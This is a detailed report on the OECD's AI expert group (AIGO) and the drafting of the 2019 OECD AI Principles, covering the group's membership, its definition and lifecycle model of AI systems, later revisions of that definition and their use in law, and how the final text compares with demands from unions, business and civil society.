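# The OECD AI Group of Experts (AIGO) and the drafting of the 2019 AI Principles

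## Why the OECD convened an AI expert group, and who sat on it (2016 to September 2018)

The AI Group of Experts at the OECD (AIGO) was an informal advisory group of 55 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to propose the content of a set of international principles for artificial intelligence. The group had no power to adopt the principles itself, but governments drew on its final document when they negotiated the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which they adopted on 22 May 2019. In its announcement, the OECD (2019) called the text the first set of intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI and acknowledged "guidance from an expert group". A month later, the G20 drew its own AI principles from the same text.

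### The OECD and its Recommendations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris where member governments, 36 of them in May 2019 and 38 today, compare policies and agree on common standards. Its Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, makes the decisions. Committees of government delegates do the detailed policy work and send proposals to the Council. A permanent secretariat organises the meetings, does research and prepares papers for the delegates. The relevant committee dates from 1982 and has changed its name several times, according to the OECD's terms of reference for outside experts (OECD, 2024). It was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2018 and has been the Digital Policy Committee since 2024. In this report, "the digital committee" refers to it under either name.

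The OECD Council can issue Decisions, which are legally binding on every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. According to the notes attached to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation is a political commitment, and Adherents (the governments that have signed up to it, whether or not they belong to the OECD) are expected to "do their best" to implement it.

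Non-binding OECD texts have influenced national laws before, though. Andrew Wyckoff, a senior OECD official, told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT in 2016 that the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines had become "the basis for many countries' privacy laws". Several people who pressed for AI principles wanted the OECD to do the same for AI.

### From a G7 meeting to an expert group

Japan pushed for international discussions on AI that would involve the OECD. In April 2016 the G7's ministers for information and communication technology met in Takamatsu, their first meeting in about 20 years, according to *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japan Times (2016) reported two weeks before the meeting that Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, would present eight principles for AI research and call for discussions involving bodies such as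 the OECD.

Accounts differ on how much the other ministers agreed to. According to a second report in The Japan Times (2016), Takaichi said after the first day that there was general support for further discussion. Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum, described an agreement that the G7 would lead international talks towards guidelines on AI development, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The ministers' joint declaration seems to have been vaguer than either account. According to the summary in the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016), they promised to support research and stressed that policy should take account of the wider effects of such technologies on society and the economy.

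Every two years the digital committee picked a new technology to examine, and for 2016 its members chose AI, with strong support from the Japanese ministry. The half-day forum took place in Paris on 17 November. Susumu Hirano, a law and policy professor at Chuo University, presented eight draft principles that Japan had modelled on the OECD privacy guidelines: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Speakers from IBM, Facebook, Google and Microsoft described their products and policy priorities. Much of the discussion was about whether people affected by an algorithm's decision could find out how it had been reached. Some participants doubted that full transparency was possible once code became too complex for humans to follow, and preferred the term "explainability", which later appeared in the Recommendation.

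Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, closed the forum with a timetable. According to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), the secretariat would do analytical work in 2017 and hold a discussion with all interested parties that September. Then, if the committee's members agreed, the OECD could consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. These steps happened in the planned order, but later than scheduled. The background note to the Recommendation presents the OECD's research since 2016 as having demonstrated the need for an international policy environment for AI. That account doesn't quite fit the timetable, because the secretariat had already raised a Recommendation at the end of this first event, before most of that research existed, though only as an option the committee could decline.

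The promised discussion became a conference in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", with more than 40 speakers. Shortly before it, the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, Frantz (2017), pointed in *Artificial intelligence* to a new reason for the OECD to act, a recent G7 declaration asking it to help keep a dialogue going on a "human centric approach to AI". The conference summary, the OECD's *AI*, records broad agreement that AI called for national and international policy frameworks, with room for adoption and growth as well as safeguards. CSISAC (2017), the council through which civil society groups advise the OECD on digital policy, went further and urged a comprehensive framework for AI similar to the privacy guidelines.

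In December a session at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, had the same title. Digital Watch's *AI* (2017) records that Wonki Min, a deputy minister in the Korean government, moderated the session and thanked Japan's ministry for its support. By then Min had become chair of the digital committee.

In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group. According to the OECD, its mandate was to "scope principles" that would encourage people to trust and adopt AI, so that a draft Recommendation could follow during 2019. This left the drafting to the committee and the decision to the Council. Whether the result would be a Recommendation was still formally open on 10 October 2018, two weeks after the group's first meeting. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides from that date, has a question mark after the words "OECD Council Recommendation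 on AI". The slides also include an outline for the experts to fill in, which runs from general principles such as human values and accountability, through operational principles for designing and running AI systems, to advice on government policy.

### The secretariat's part

Karine Perset, one of the two OECD officials behind those slides, is the staff member whose work on the project is easiest to follow. She was a contact for the 2016 forum. *AI* (Porciuncula and Yokomori, 2017), a proposal for the December 2017 session, listed her and Nobu Nishigata as co-organisers. Yokomori was a Japanese ministry official on secondment to the OECD. By October 2018 Perset and Nishigata were explaining the expert group to parliamentarians. Perset therefore helped organise and present the work from its first public event onwards, but this evidence does not establish which passages, if any, she wrote.

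Wyckoff, who was more senior, directed the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, the department responsible for digital policy. He opened the 2016 forum by thanking Japan for encouraging the OECD to take up the subject. He was not an enthusiast at first, and told Japan SPOTLIGHT that spring that there was "a little bit of hype at the moment". In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (Dixon, 2019), Pam Dixon, head of the World Privacy Forum and a member of the expert group, thanked him, Min and Carblanc for their leadership. Her thanks, written on the day the committee approved the draft, are good evidence that Wyckoff backed the project, but not of what he did in it.

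The secretariat's most tangible power was that it could invite experts itself, although governments and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most of the group. After the first meeting, on 24 and 25 September 2018, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD mentioned "a handful of invited experts" in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The final list has 13 invited experts, nearly a quarter of the group.

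### The 55 members

The membership list that the OECD published gives the delegation or committee for which each person sat.

| Seat | Members |
|---|---|
| Governments of OECD countries (20 countries) | 27 |
| Governments of non-member countries (3 countries) | 4 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC, the business advisory committee) | 4 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
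| Technical community (ITAC, the internet technical committee) | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |
| **Total** | **55** |

Government and Commission delegations held 33 seats, or 60 per cent, but six of their members were not officials. Japan sent two professors, Hirano and Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. New Zealand's only member, Olivia Erdelyi, was a university lecturer, and Slovenia's, Marko Grobelnik, was an AI researcher at the Jozef Stefan Institute. Canada's member and one of Russia's two came from research organisations. The other 27, just under half the group, worked for ministries, public agencies or the Commission. It is unclear how freely a professor appointed by a government could speak. Hirano had already presented the Japanese government's principles to the committee in 2016.

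The small number of business seats understates the industry's presence. The list omits the employers of two of the four business members, but the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) names the companies as Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Five of the invited experts also came from companies or AI laboratories, including Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding, who co-led the ethics and society team at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. That makes nine people from the industry, two of them from Google and its subsidiary. Counting invited experts also raises civil society's number from two to four, by adding Dixon and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, while the unions stay at two. Harvard and MIT had two invited experts each.

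Korea and the United States had three members each, more than any other country. Sixteen of the 36 OECD countries, including Italy, Spain and Norway, had no government nominee. Three countries outside the OECD were represented, Russia by two members and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates by one each. China had no members, and its being outside the OECD cannot fully explain why. The committee already knew about Chinese work on AI, because the French researcher Yves Demazeau had told it at the 2016 forum about the Chinese government's AI initiative and the large investments of Baidu and Alibaba.

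Min chaired the group while also chairing the digital committee, which would turn the experts' proposal into a draft for governments. He held the committee post for two years from 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dr. Jang Yong-seok Appointed Chair of OECD Science and Technology Policy Committee*. The group extended a discussion already two years old, since at least seven members, including Min, had spoken at or moderated the OECD's AI events of 2016 and 2017. The others included Hirano; Cyrus Hodes, who now sat for the Emirates; Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft; and Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil society member.

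The membership list shows who could propose wording early. Large American technology companies were well placed to do so, and China had no chance at all. The list is much weaker evidence of whose wording survived, because it records neither attendance nor who spoke, and one persuasive researcher may have had more influence than three silent diplomats. Governments could also influence the text later. Italy, for example, had no expert in the group, but it had a delegate on the digital committee and an ambassador on the Council. Having an expert in the group also did not predict whether a country would sign up to the Recommendation in May 2019. The six countries outside the OECD that did so (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) had no one in the group, while Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had experts in it but were not among the first signatories.

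### The European Commission's parallel group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was about the same size as the OECD group and worked on much the same subject in the same months. The Commission appointed 52 people to it on 14 June 2018, according to *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The two groups are easy to confuse, and they were in contact at least through the two Commission officials who sat on the OECD group.

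Anyone with the right experience could apply to join the European group. The Commission ran an open call from 9 March to 9 April 2018, which drew 500 applications according to AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that won a seat. For the OECD group, delegations nominated members and the secretariat invited others. EU commissioner Thierry Breton told the European Parliament that the European group in its final form had 50 members, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). Industry's share was 46 per cent, against about 16 per cent in the OECD group even on the wider count. The European group as first appointed also had more women, 22 of 52, compared with 15 of 55 in the OECD group, going by the titles on the OECD's list.

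The mandates differed as well. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists two tasks for the European group: ethical guidance for people who develop and use AI, and policy recommendations to feed into EU lawmaking. That group advised the Commission, which can propose binding laws. The OECD's experts were preparing a text for governments to negotiate among themselves. Officials made up half of the OECD group, which suited that purpose because it gave some early indication of what governments would accept. It also made it hard for outsiders to distinguish the experts' judgement from the first round of the negotiation.

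The groups' publications reflected this difference. The European group issued its policy recommendations of June 2019 under its own name. The OECD published its group's deliberations as number 291 in a series of OECD papers, listed itself as the author, and stated in the abstract only that the work "informed" the draft Recommendation.

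## What the expert group discussed and produced (September 2018 to February 2019)

Besides its proposal for the principles, the expert group described what an AI system is and the stages it goes through. Its definition of an AI system became its most widely copied work, and parts of it now appear in European and American law.

### The four meetings

The fullest account of the first meeting, in Paris in September 2018, comes from the trade unions. Their members in the group were Anna Byhovskaya of the TUAC secretariat and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international union federation. TUAC complained that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training" and that some debates left out collective bargaining and funds to help workers through the transition. It wanted a right to an explanation, compulsory testing, and humans to stay in command of AI systems. TUAC did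 not report how other members responded.

The group met again in Paris in November and set up two subgroups that month. Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, and Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico moderated the first subgroup, "What is AI", according to the OECD list of participants. They were to describe an AI system accurately, in terms that non-specialists could follow and that would not depend on any one technology. The computer scientists Nozha Boujemaa and Jim Kurose moderated the second, "AI system lifecycle".

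In January 2019 the group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*, a notice about Pam Dixon's participation, says the meeting ran from 15 to 17 January and was held to continue discussing a framework of principles. Michael Dukakis Institute's *The first MIT AI Policy Congress* instead mentions a two-day OECD meeting, held alongside a public conference on 18 January. The conference covered ethics, public accountability and the differences between industries such as transport and medicine, but this doesn't show what the experts discussed at their own meeting.

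The group last met in Dubai, at the World Government Summit, an annual conference hosted by the United Arab Emirates. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* dates the meeting to 7 to 9 February and says it was held to complete the discussions. The group approved its diagrams of an AI system and of the lifecycle that month. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 OF 39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which describes a later OECD session, the group also "completed its recommendations to the OECD" in Dubai. The subgroups therefore had about three months to work.

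Very little is public about what happened in the meetings. The World Privacy Forum's notices are calendar entries, World Government Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD* is a short item in a conference programme, and the OECD's background note to the Recommendation gives only places and months. The OECD does not appear to have published minutes, attendance records or successive drafts. The public record therefore shows when the group approved its diagrams, but not who drew them, which alternatives the members rejected or how they settled disagreements.

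### The group's paper and its model of an AI system

The OECD published the group's 28-page paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, on 15 November 2019, nine months after the Dubai meeting and almost six months after governments adopted the Recommendation. The abstract highlights the work of the two subgroups: a "common understanding" of what an AI system is and a framework for its lifecycle.

The description and the lifecycle were already public by then. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book published in June 2019 for a wider readership, sets out both in its first chapter and reproduces three diagrams that the group had approved in February. According to its foreword, the digital committee had cleared the book for publication on 10 April.

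The group based its model on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that describes an AI system as an agent that perceives its environment and acts on it. In the group's model, the environment is whatever the system can observe and influence. It may be real, which for the group included social and mental environments as well as physical ones, or virtual, like a board game. A system can usually observe only part of a real environment but can generally observe all of a virtual one.

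Sensors collect raw data from the environment. The operational logic uses the data to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision that serves a given set of objectives. Actuators use this output to change the environment. Sensors and actuators can be machines or people.

A second diagram shows the inside of the operational logic. The central part is a model, which represents all or part of the environment. People can build the model from expert knowledge, or software can derive it from data. Using the model to reach an answer is a separate step, which the group called model interpretation or inference. A simple set of fixed rules may give one answer, while a probabilistic model may give several, each with a level of confidence.

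The OECD's example of a credit-scoring system shows how the parts fit together:

1. The objective is to assess whether applicants are creditworthy. The environment includes the borrowers, the loans they receive and their repayments.
2. The system takes in historical data on people's profiles and repayments, along with a set of rules written by people.
3. It builds a model from these inputs, for example a statistical model that links features of a borrower's profile to the chance of repayment.
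4. When someone applies for a loan, the system runs the applicant's details through the model and produces a score, which is a recommendation to grant or refuse the loan.
5. Someone or something acts on the score. If a loan officer makes the decision, the officer is the actuator. If the bank's software refuses the loan automatically, the software is.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) notes that the group's paper counts actuators among the three main elements of every AI system. A bank's scoring software would then be incomplete without the staff who act on the score, so the complete system would consist partly of employees. That would be awkward in a law that has to identify who made or sold a system. It is more useful in a general description of how AI affects people, because it includes the loan officer's part in the outcome.

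### The lifecycle

The lifecycle subgroup divided the life of an AI system into four phases:

| Phase | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Design, data and modelling | Setting objectives and assumptions, collecting and cleaning data, building or choosing a model |
| Verification and validation | Testing and tuning the model |
| Deployment | Piloting, checking compatibility with older systems, ensuring legal compliance, managing changes in the organisation |
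| Operation and monitoring | Running the system and continually assessing its intended and unintended effects |

The phases can overlap or repeat. Monitoring may reveal a fault that requires developers to return to the data, and the operator may decide to retire the system at any point while it is running. The OECD acknowledged that much of this resembles ordinary software development. It identified the main difference as the central role of data, and of models that depend on data for training and evaluation. It also said the framework was neither a new technical standard nor a set of instructions.

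The lifecycle made it possible to hold different people accountable for different parts of an AI system's development and use, rather than apply a principle of accountability to "AI" in general. The Recommendation defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in the lifecycle, and calls on them to manage risks in each phase according to their roles and their ability to act. Suppose a bank buys its credit-scoring system from a software company. If the company trained the model on records that left out most young borrowers, the fault arose in the first phase, where the company had control. If the bank then used the model in a country for which nobody had tested it, the fault arose in deployment. The lifecycle helps locate each fault, but it contains no rule for dividing the blame when both organisations have made mistakes.

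After the group finished, Kurose presented the work to the successor network, ONE AI, in February 2020, according to the OECD record of the meeting. Sun and colleagues found that a 2022 standard on AI terminology from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC refers to the group's paper in its account of the lifecycle.

### How the definition changed

OECD publications give two versions of the group's definition. In the group's paper, as Sun and colleagues quote it, an AI system influences its environment "for a given set of Objectives". *Artificial Intelligence in Society* attributes to the group a version with "human-defined objectives", the phrase also used in the Recommendation. The digital committee cleared the book in April 2019, a month after approving the draft Recommendation, so the book may have copied the negotiated wording. If so, "human-defined" came from governments or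 the secretariat rather than the experts. With no drafts to compare, this is only a plausible guess.

The Recommendation also left out the half of the definition that explained how a system works, keeping only what it does. In both versions attributed to the group, a system perceives an environment, turns its perceptions into a model and uses the model to produce options.

The OECD Council replaced the definition on 8 November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The main changes were as follows.

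| Element | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How outputs arise | Not mentioned | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | The same three, plus "content" |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy and change | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varying levels of autonomy "and adaptiveness after deployment" |

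The new wording on objectives covers systems that learn goals from examples, without a person writing those goals down. It is also closer to the group's paper, which had not specified who set the objectives. The reference to inference also came back from the experts' longer text. It helps distinguish AI from software that only carries out instructions, although how well depends on how broadly one reads "infers".

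Adding "content" to the list of outputs extended the definition to systems that generate text, images and sound. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which *International definitions of AI* reproduces, listed content among the outputs before the OECD did.

Changing "real" to "physical" makes the contrast with "virtual" clearer, since a virtual environment can have real effects. But "physical", read literally, could exclude the social and mental environments that the experts had included under "real". The glossary in the Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, which draws on the OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum, addresses this by including human behaviour and biological signals among the things an environment can describe. The reference to adaptiveness covers systems that keep learning in use. The OECD had already noted in its 2019 book that some machine-learning systems "can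 iterate and evolve over time".

The changes make a difference for a chatbot asked to write a short poem. Under the 2019 wording, the chatbot is clearly machine-based, and its developers and the user have both set objectives for it, but a poem isn't a prediction, a recommendation or a decision in the ordinary sense. The chatbot does technically predict each successive word, but that describes the mechanism better than the result. Under the 2023 wording, the poem is content, and the chatbot infers from the request how to write it. It makes no difference whether its style came from explicit instructions or from training data. The chatbot also doesn't have to adapt after deployment, because the definition allows systems to vary in this respect.

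An older kind of chatbot, which matches keywords to prewritten replies, fits the 2019 wording comfortably because it can recommend a product for an objective that people have defined. But it is doubtful whether it "infers" anything.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, fit the experts' original model well. The group also called an AI system an "intelligent agent". An agent that reads a web page, then books a flight, has something like a sensor and an actuator, and the booking is a decision even under the 2019 wording.

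### The definition in law

The United States put the group's longer description into federal law. The definition in title 15, section 9401 of the US Code, which Saint Louis University reproduces in a library guide, includes the three steps that the Recommendation left out. But it omits the OECD book's wording that allowed for models people build manually. It refers only to analysis "in an automated manner", so a model written entirely by human experts may fall outside the American definition.

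The OECD and the European Union influenced each other's definitions of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act borrowed "human-defined objectives" from the OECD Recommendation and added a list of techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. While the EU was still negotiating the act, the OECD revised its own definition, partly to help align it with the European work, according to passages of the explanatory memorandum quoted by Sun and colleagues. The final AI Act of 2024 adopted most of the revised OECD text.

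The wording still differs in places. Article 3(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 text, and adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD puts both features in a separate sentence about how AI systems vary.

A larger difference comes from Recital 12, which is in the Act's explanatory preamble, outside the definition itself. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The OECD's approach is broader because it treats rules and knowledge supplied by people as one kind of input. If a bank's staff write a scorecard that awards points for a steady job and deducts them for missed payments, software that applies it could be an AI system for the OECD but probably not for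 the EU.

Many credit-scoring systems fall between these cases because they rely on fairly simple statistical models. The AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether such models have the capability to infer, which the Act's definition requires. The OECD's standard example of an AI system may therefore fall outside the Act, which borrowed the OECD's definition.

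The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, stayed closer to the OECD's wording. Its 2024 framework convention on AI repeats the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word, except that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence environments.

### The dispute over models and systems

The most detailed criticism of the OECD's terminology concerns the difference between an AI model and an AI system. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most official definitions to the OECD and to Russell and Norvig's textbook. They argue that successive OECD texts "compounded rather than resolved" the confusion between the two terms.

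In the group's paper, the model was a representation of the environment, and the operational logic was the whole process of turning inputs into outputs. A diagram in the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model", although the text still defined a model as a representation. The 2024 explanatory memorandum uses "model" for both a representation and a function that turns inputs into outputs, as well as for a component of a system. It even applies the term to the decision rule of a system that learns by trial and error without any representation of its environment.

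This matters because the EU AI Act gives different duties to model providers and system providers. Sun and colleagues cite Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 over its handling of personal data. The ban applied to the service, but the data may have remained in the underlying model.

Their case is stronger against the later texts than against the expert group, since they describe the 2019 model as "clearly a component within the system". They also object that the group never defined "actionable representation", its term for a model, and compare the phrase with a narrow technical usage in machine learning research. But they accept that the OECD appears to have meant only that a model can inform actions, which is clear enough for a policy paper.

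In the memorandum, the OECD partly defended its wording. It acknowledged that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist", and explained that the definition of an AI system intentionally leaves liability to each jurisdiction. Sun and colleagues agree that open wording suits a non-binding text, but it causes problems when lawmakers copy it into rules that have to identify who is responsible for what.

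For systems based on neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. If a bank used a neural network to score loan applicants, the network would be the model, and the system would also include the software that received applications and returned scores. The loan officer, whom the expert group could count as an actuator, would no longer be part of the system.

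## From the experts' proposal to an agreement between governments (February to June 2019)

The expert group produced a proposal. The digital committee developed a draft Recommendation from it, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result in March 2019. The Council adopted it in May. Accounts of the OECD AI Principles often credit the expert group with writing the Principles themselves. In The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, published a week after the adoption, Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, described them as "developed by more than 50 international and multidisciplinary experts".

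### From Dubai to the March meeting

After their January meeting, the experts had a draft with a preamble and two sets of principles, one general and one for policymakers, according to a 2019 briefing on AI policy in Japan and abroad by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *国内外の動向及び国際的な議論の動向*. The October 2018 outline had included separate operational principles for designing and running AI systems, so the group had apparently merged those with the general ones.

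Javier Juárez Mojica, who co-moderated the subgroup on the definition, described the last meeting in a report to his employer, Mexico's telecommunications regulator. The meeting was scheduled for eleven hours over 8 and 9 February, according to the attached agenda (Juárez Mojica, 2019). He wrote that the experts reviewed the wording and structure exhaustively and approved the document "in general". Mexican legislators use that phrase when they accept a bill as a whole before settling its individual articles, though he may not have meant it so strictly.

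*国内外の動向* (2019), a briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office dated 28 February, lists the two headings in the text the experts had agreed: principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI, and national policies and international co-operation. The Recommendation has the same two headings, which is good evidence that its basic structure came from the experts. The secretariat was to write a draft Recommendation from their text in time for a special meeting of the digital committee.

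That meeting took place in Paris on 14 and 15 March. Pam Dixon, who had been a member of the expert group, attended for civil society. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* (2019) described the experts' task as preparing "an initial draft". According to Dixon, the committee gave its approval at about 4 pm on the Friday, 34 days after the experts had finished in Dubai.

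According to a 2019 report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the committee's delegates amended the draft to reflect their discussion and then approved it. Neither that report nor the OECD's background note lists the amendments. One difference is that the experts' document, as Juárez Mojica describes it, had explanatory diagrams attached, while the Recommendation has none. It is much harder to tell whether governments added limiting phrases such as "appropriate to the context". These could easily have been in the experts' draft already, since about half of the experts were themselves officials and others came from industry.

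The Japanese ministry also claimed a major contribution for Japan, whose experts had presented its domestic principles to the group. Four of the eight draft principles that Japan put forward in 2016 (transparency, security, safety and accountability) appear in the headings of the Recommendation. But these four were common in other lists of AI principles by then, so the overlap only weakly supports the claim.

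### The ten principles in their 2019 form

Adherents undertake to promote and implement all ten provisions. The first five mostly concern AI actors, such as developers and operators, and the other five are for governments. Companies do not sign the Recommendation, so they are only urged to follow it. The table summarises the 2019 text published by the OECD.

| Principle | What it asks | Main limits |
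|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | All stakeholders, including people whom AI affects, should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality and protection of nature | Gives examples but no targets |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors should uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Safeguards depend on the context and the state of the art |
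| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with AI, enable those affected to understand the outcome, and enable those adversely affected to challenge it | Information depends on the context and the state of the art |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions; AI actors should ensure traceability and manage risks in every phase | Rules out only "unreasonable" safety risk; traceability depends on the context and the state of the art, and risk management on role, context and ability to act |
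| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors should answer for whether their systems work properly and for keeping to the other four principles | Depends on role, context and the state of the art |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Governments should consider long-term public investment in research and open datasets, and encourage private investment | "Consider" |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Governments should foster access to technology, infrastructure and ways of sharing AI knowledge, and consider mechanisms such as data trusts | "As appropriate"; "consider" |
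| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Governments should help trustworthy AI move from research to use, consider controlled environments for testing, and review their regulations | "As appropriate"; "consider" |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Governments should equip people with skills, take steps towards a fair transition for workers, and promote responsible use of AI at work | "Take steps"; "aim to ensure" that people share the benefits |
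| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments should work together on the principles, share knowledge, promote global technical standards and develop comparable metrics | Knowledge sharing "as appropriate" |

The reference to context allows lighter duties for a system that recommends films than for one that helps diagnose cancer. The reference to the state of the art means that nobody has to provide an explanation that existing methods can't produce, and that the duty grows as methods improve. Both ideas are sensible, but the Recommendation doesn't define either phrase or establish who decides what the context requires.

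The limits also matter more in some provisions than in others. Under principle 1.2, the duty to respect human rights is unqualified, and only the safeguards depend on context. At the other extreme, under the first half of recommendation 2.1, governments need only consider investing in research, so a government that considered it and decided against it would still have complied.

### A refused loan

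Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, and the system gives a self-employed woman a score too low for a loan.

Under the transparency principle, the bank should make her aware that an AI system was involved and enable her to understand the refusal. Because the refusal harms her, the bank should also give her plain information about the factors and logic behind it so that she can challenge it. Her score alone would not help her do this, but learning that her income had varied too much over two years would, because she could correct a mistake or send better records. If the model is so complex that existing methods can explain it only approximately, an approximate explanation would probably be enough. The bank might argue that the context justifies withholding details that would help fraudsters.

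She may suspect that the system marks down applicants from her neighbourhood, where most people belong to an ethnic minority. The bank and the software company should respect non-discrimination throughout the system's lifecycle, so deleting ethnicity from the data might not be enough if postcodes stand in for it. But the Recommendation contains no test of fairness. Such a test could require equal approval rates across ethnic groups or equally accurate predictions of repayment, and a system often can't achieve both. A loan officer with the power to reverse the refusal would be a suitable safeguard, although the Recommendation gives "capacity for human determination" only as an example.

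Each organisation would be accountable according to its role in the lifecycle, and good records of the data and decisions would help the bank and the software company find the fault. None of this entitles the woman to compensation, a hearing before a regulator or a reply by a certain date. She would need national law for those, and the preamble acknowledges that existing rules on human rights, consumer protection and personal data are already relevant to AI.

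### What unions, business and civil society obtained

The trade unions got most of the subjects they raised into the Recommendation, but few of the obligations they wanted. The table compares the demands TUAC published in autumn 2018 with the Recommendation.

| Union demand | The 2019 text |
|---|---|
| Humans in command | "Capacity for human determination", as one possible safeguard |
| Right of explanation | Information that AI actors "should" provide, including in the workplace, but no right |
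| Collective bargaining | Not mentioned by name; "internationally recognised labour rights" and social dialogue (talks between unions, employers and governments) |
| Funded transition | Training and support for displaced workers, with no commitment of money |
| Audits and compulsory testing | Risk management in each phase, with neither audits nor tests required |
| No "humanised" robots or AI | Nothing |

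The reference to labour rights is more useful to unions than it looks, because the UN's International Labour Organization counts collective bargaining among the fundamental rights at work. But an employer could still satisfy much of the text without negotiating over an AI system.

Business had less reason to be disappointed with the Recommendation. USCIB reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" it and that committee delegates and stakeholders uniformly praised it. USCIB represents American companies and had a reason to advertise their influence. Business at OECD, the advisory committee also called BIAC, made its wider position clearer in publications after the adoption. Its *Implementing OECD AI principles* presents seven examples of company practice and urges governments to involve all interested parties in regulation. A later paper favours principles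 that "protect users while preserving openness and innovation".

The 2019 text fits those preferences closely. Its preamble supports a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", recommendation 2.3 encourages controlled testing, and the text contains no bans, licences or mandatory audits. That doesn't prove that the companies wrote these passages, because many of the governments involved wanted AI investment as much as the companies did.

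On 23 October 2018, a month after the experts first met, a civil society coalition called The Public Voice released a more demanding alternative in Brussels, the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the American organisation of group member Marc Rotenberg, had set up the coalition. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations supported the guidelines, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, also endorsed them.

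There are twelve guidelines: two rights, eight obligations on institutions and two prohibitions. The rights are to transparency and to human determination. One obligation concerns the ability to shut a system down. The prohibitions in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* are the furthest from the OECD's approach, because they contain no exception for context:

- No institution may set up or maintain a secret profiling system. The explanatory memorandum from The Public Voice gives as reasons the growing imbalance of information between institutions and individuals and the need for independent accountability.
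- No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents. The concern here was a single number that a government could use for many purposes.

CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced that CSISAC, the OECD's civil society council, would use the guidelines as its main reference and propose them as a reference for OECD policy. The Recommendation doesn't cite them. Its preamble lists earlier OECD texts, the UN's development goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then refers generally to work in "non-governmental fora".

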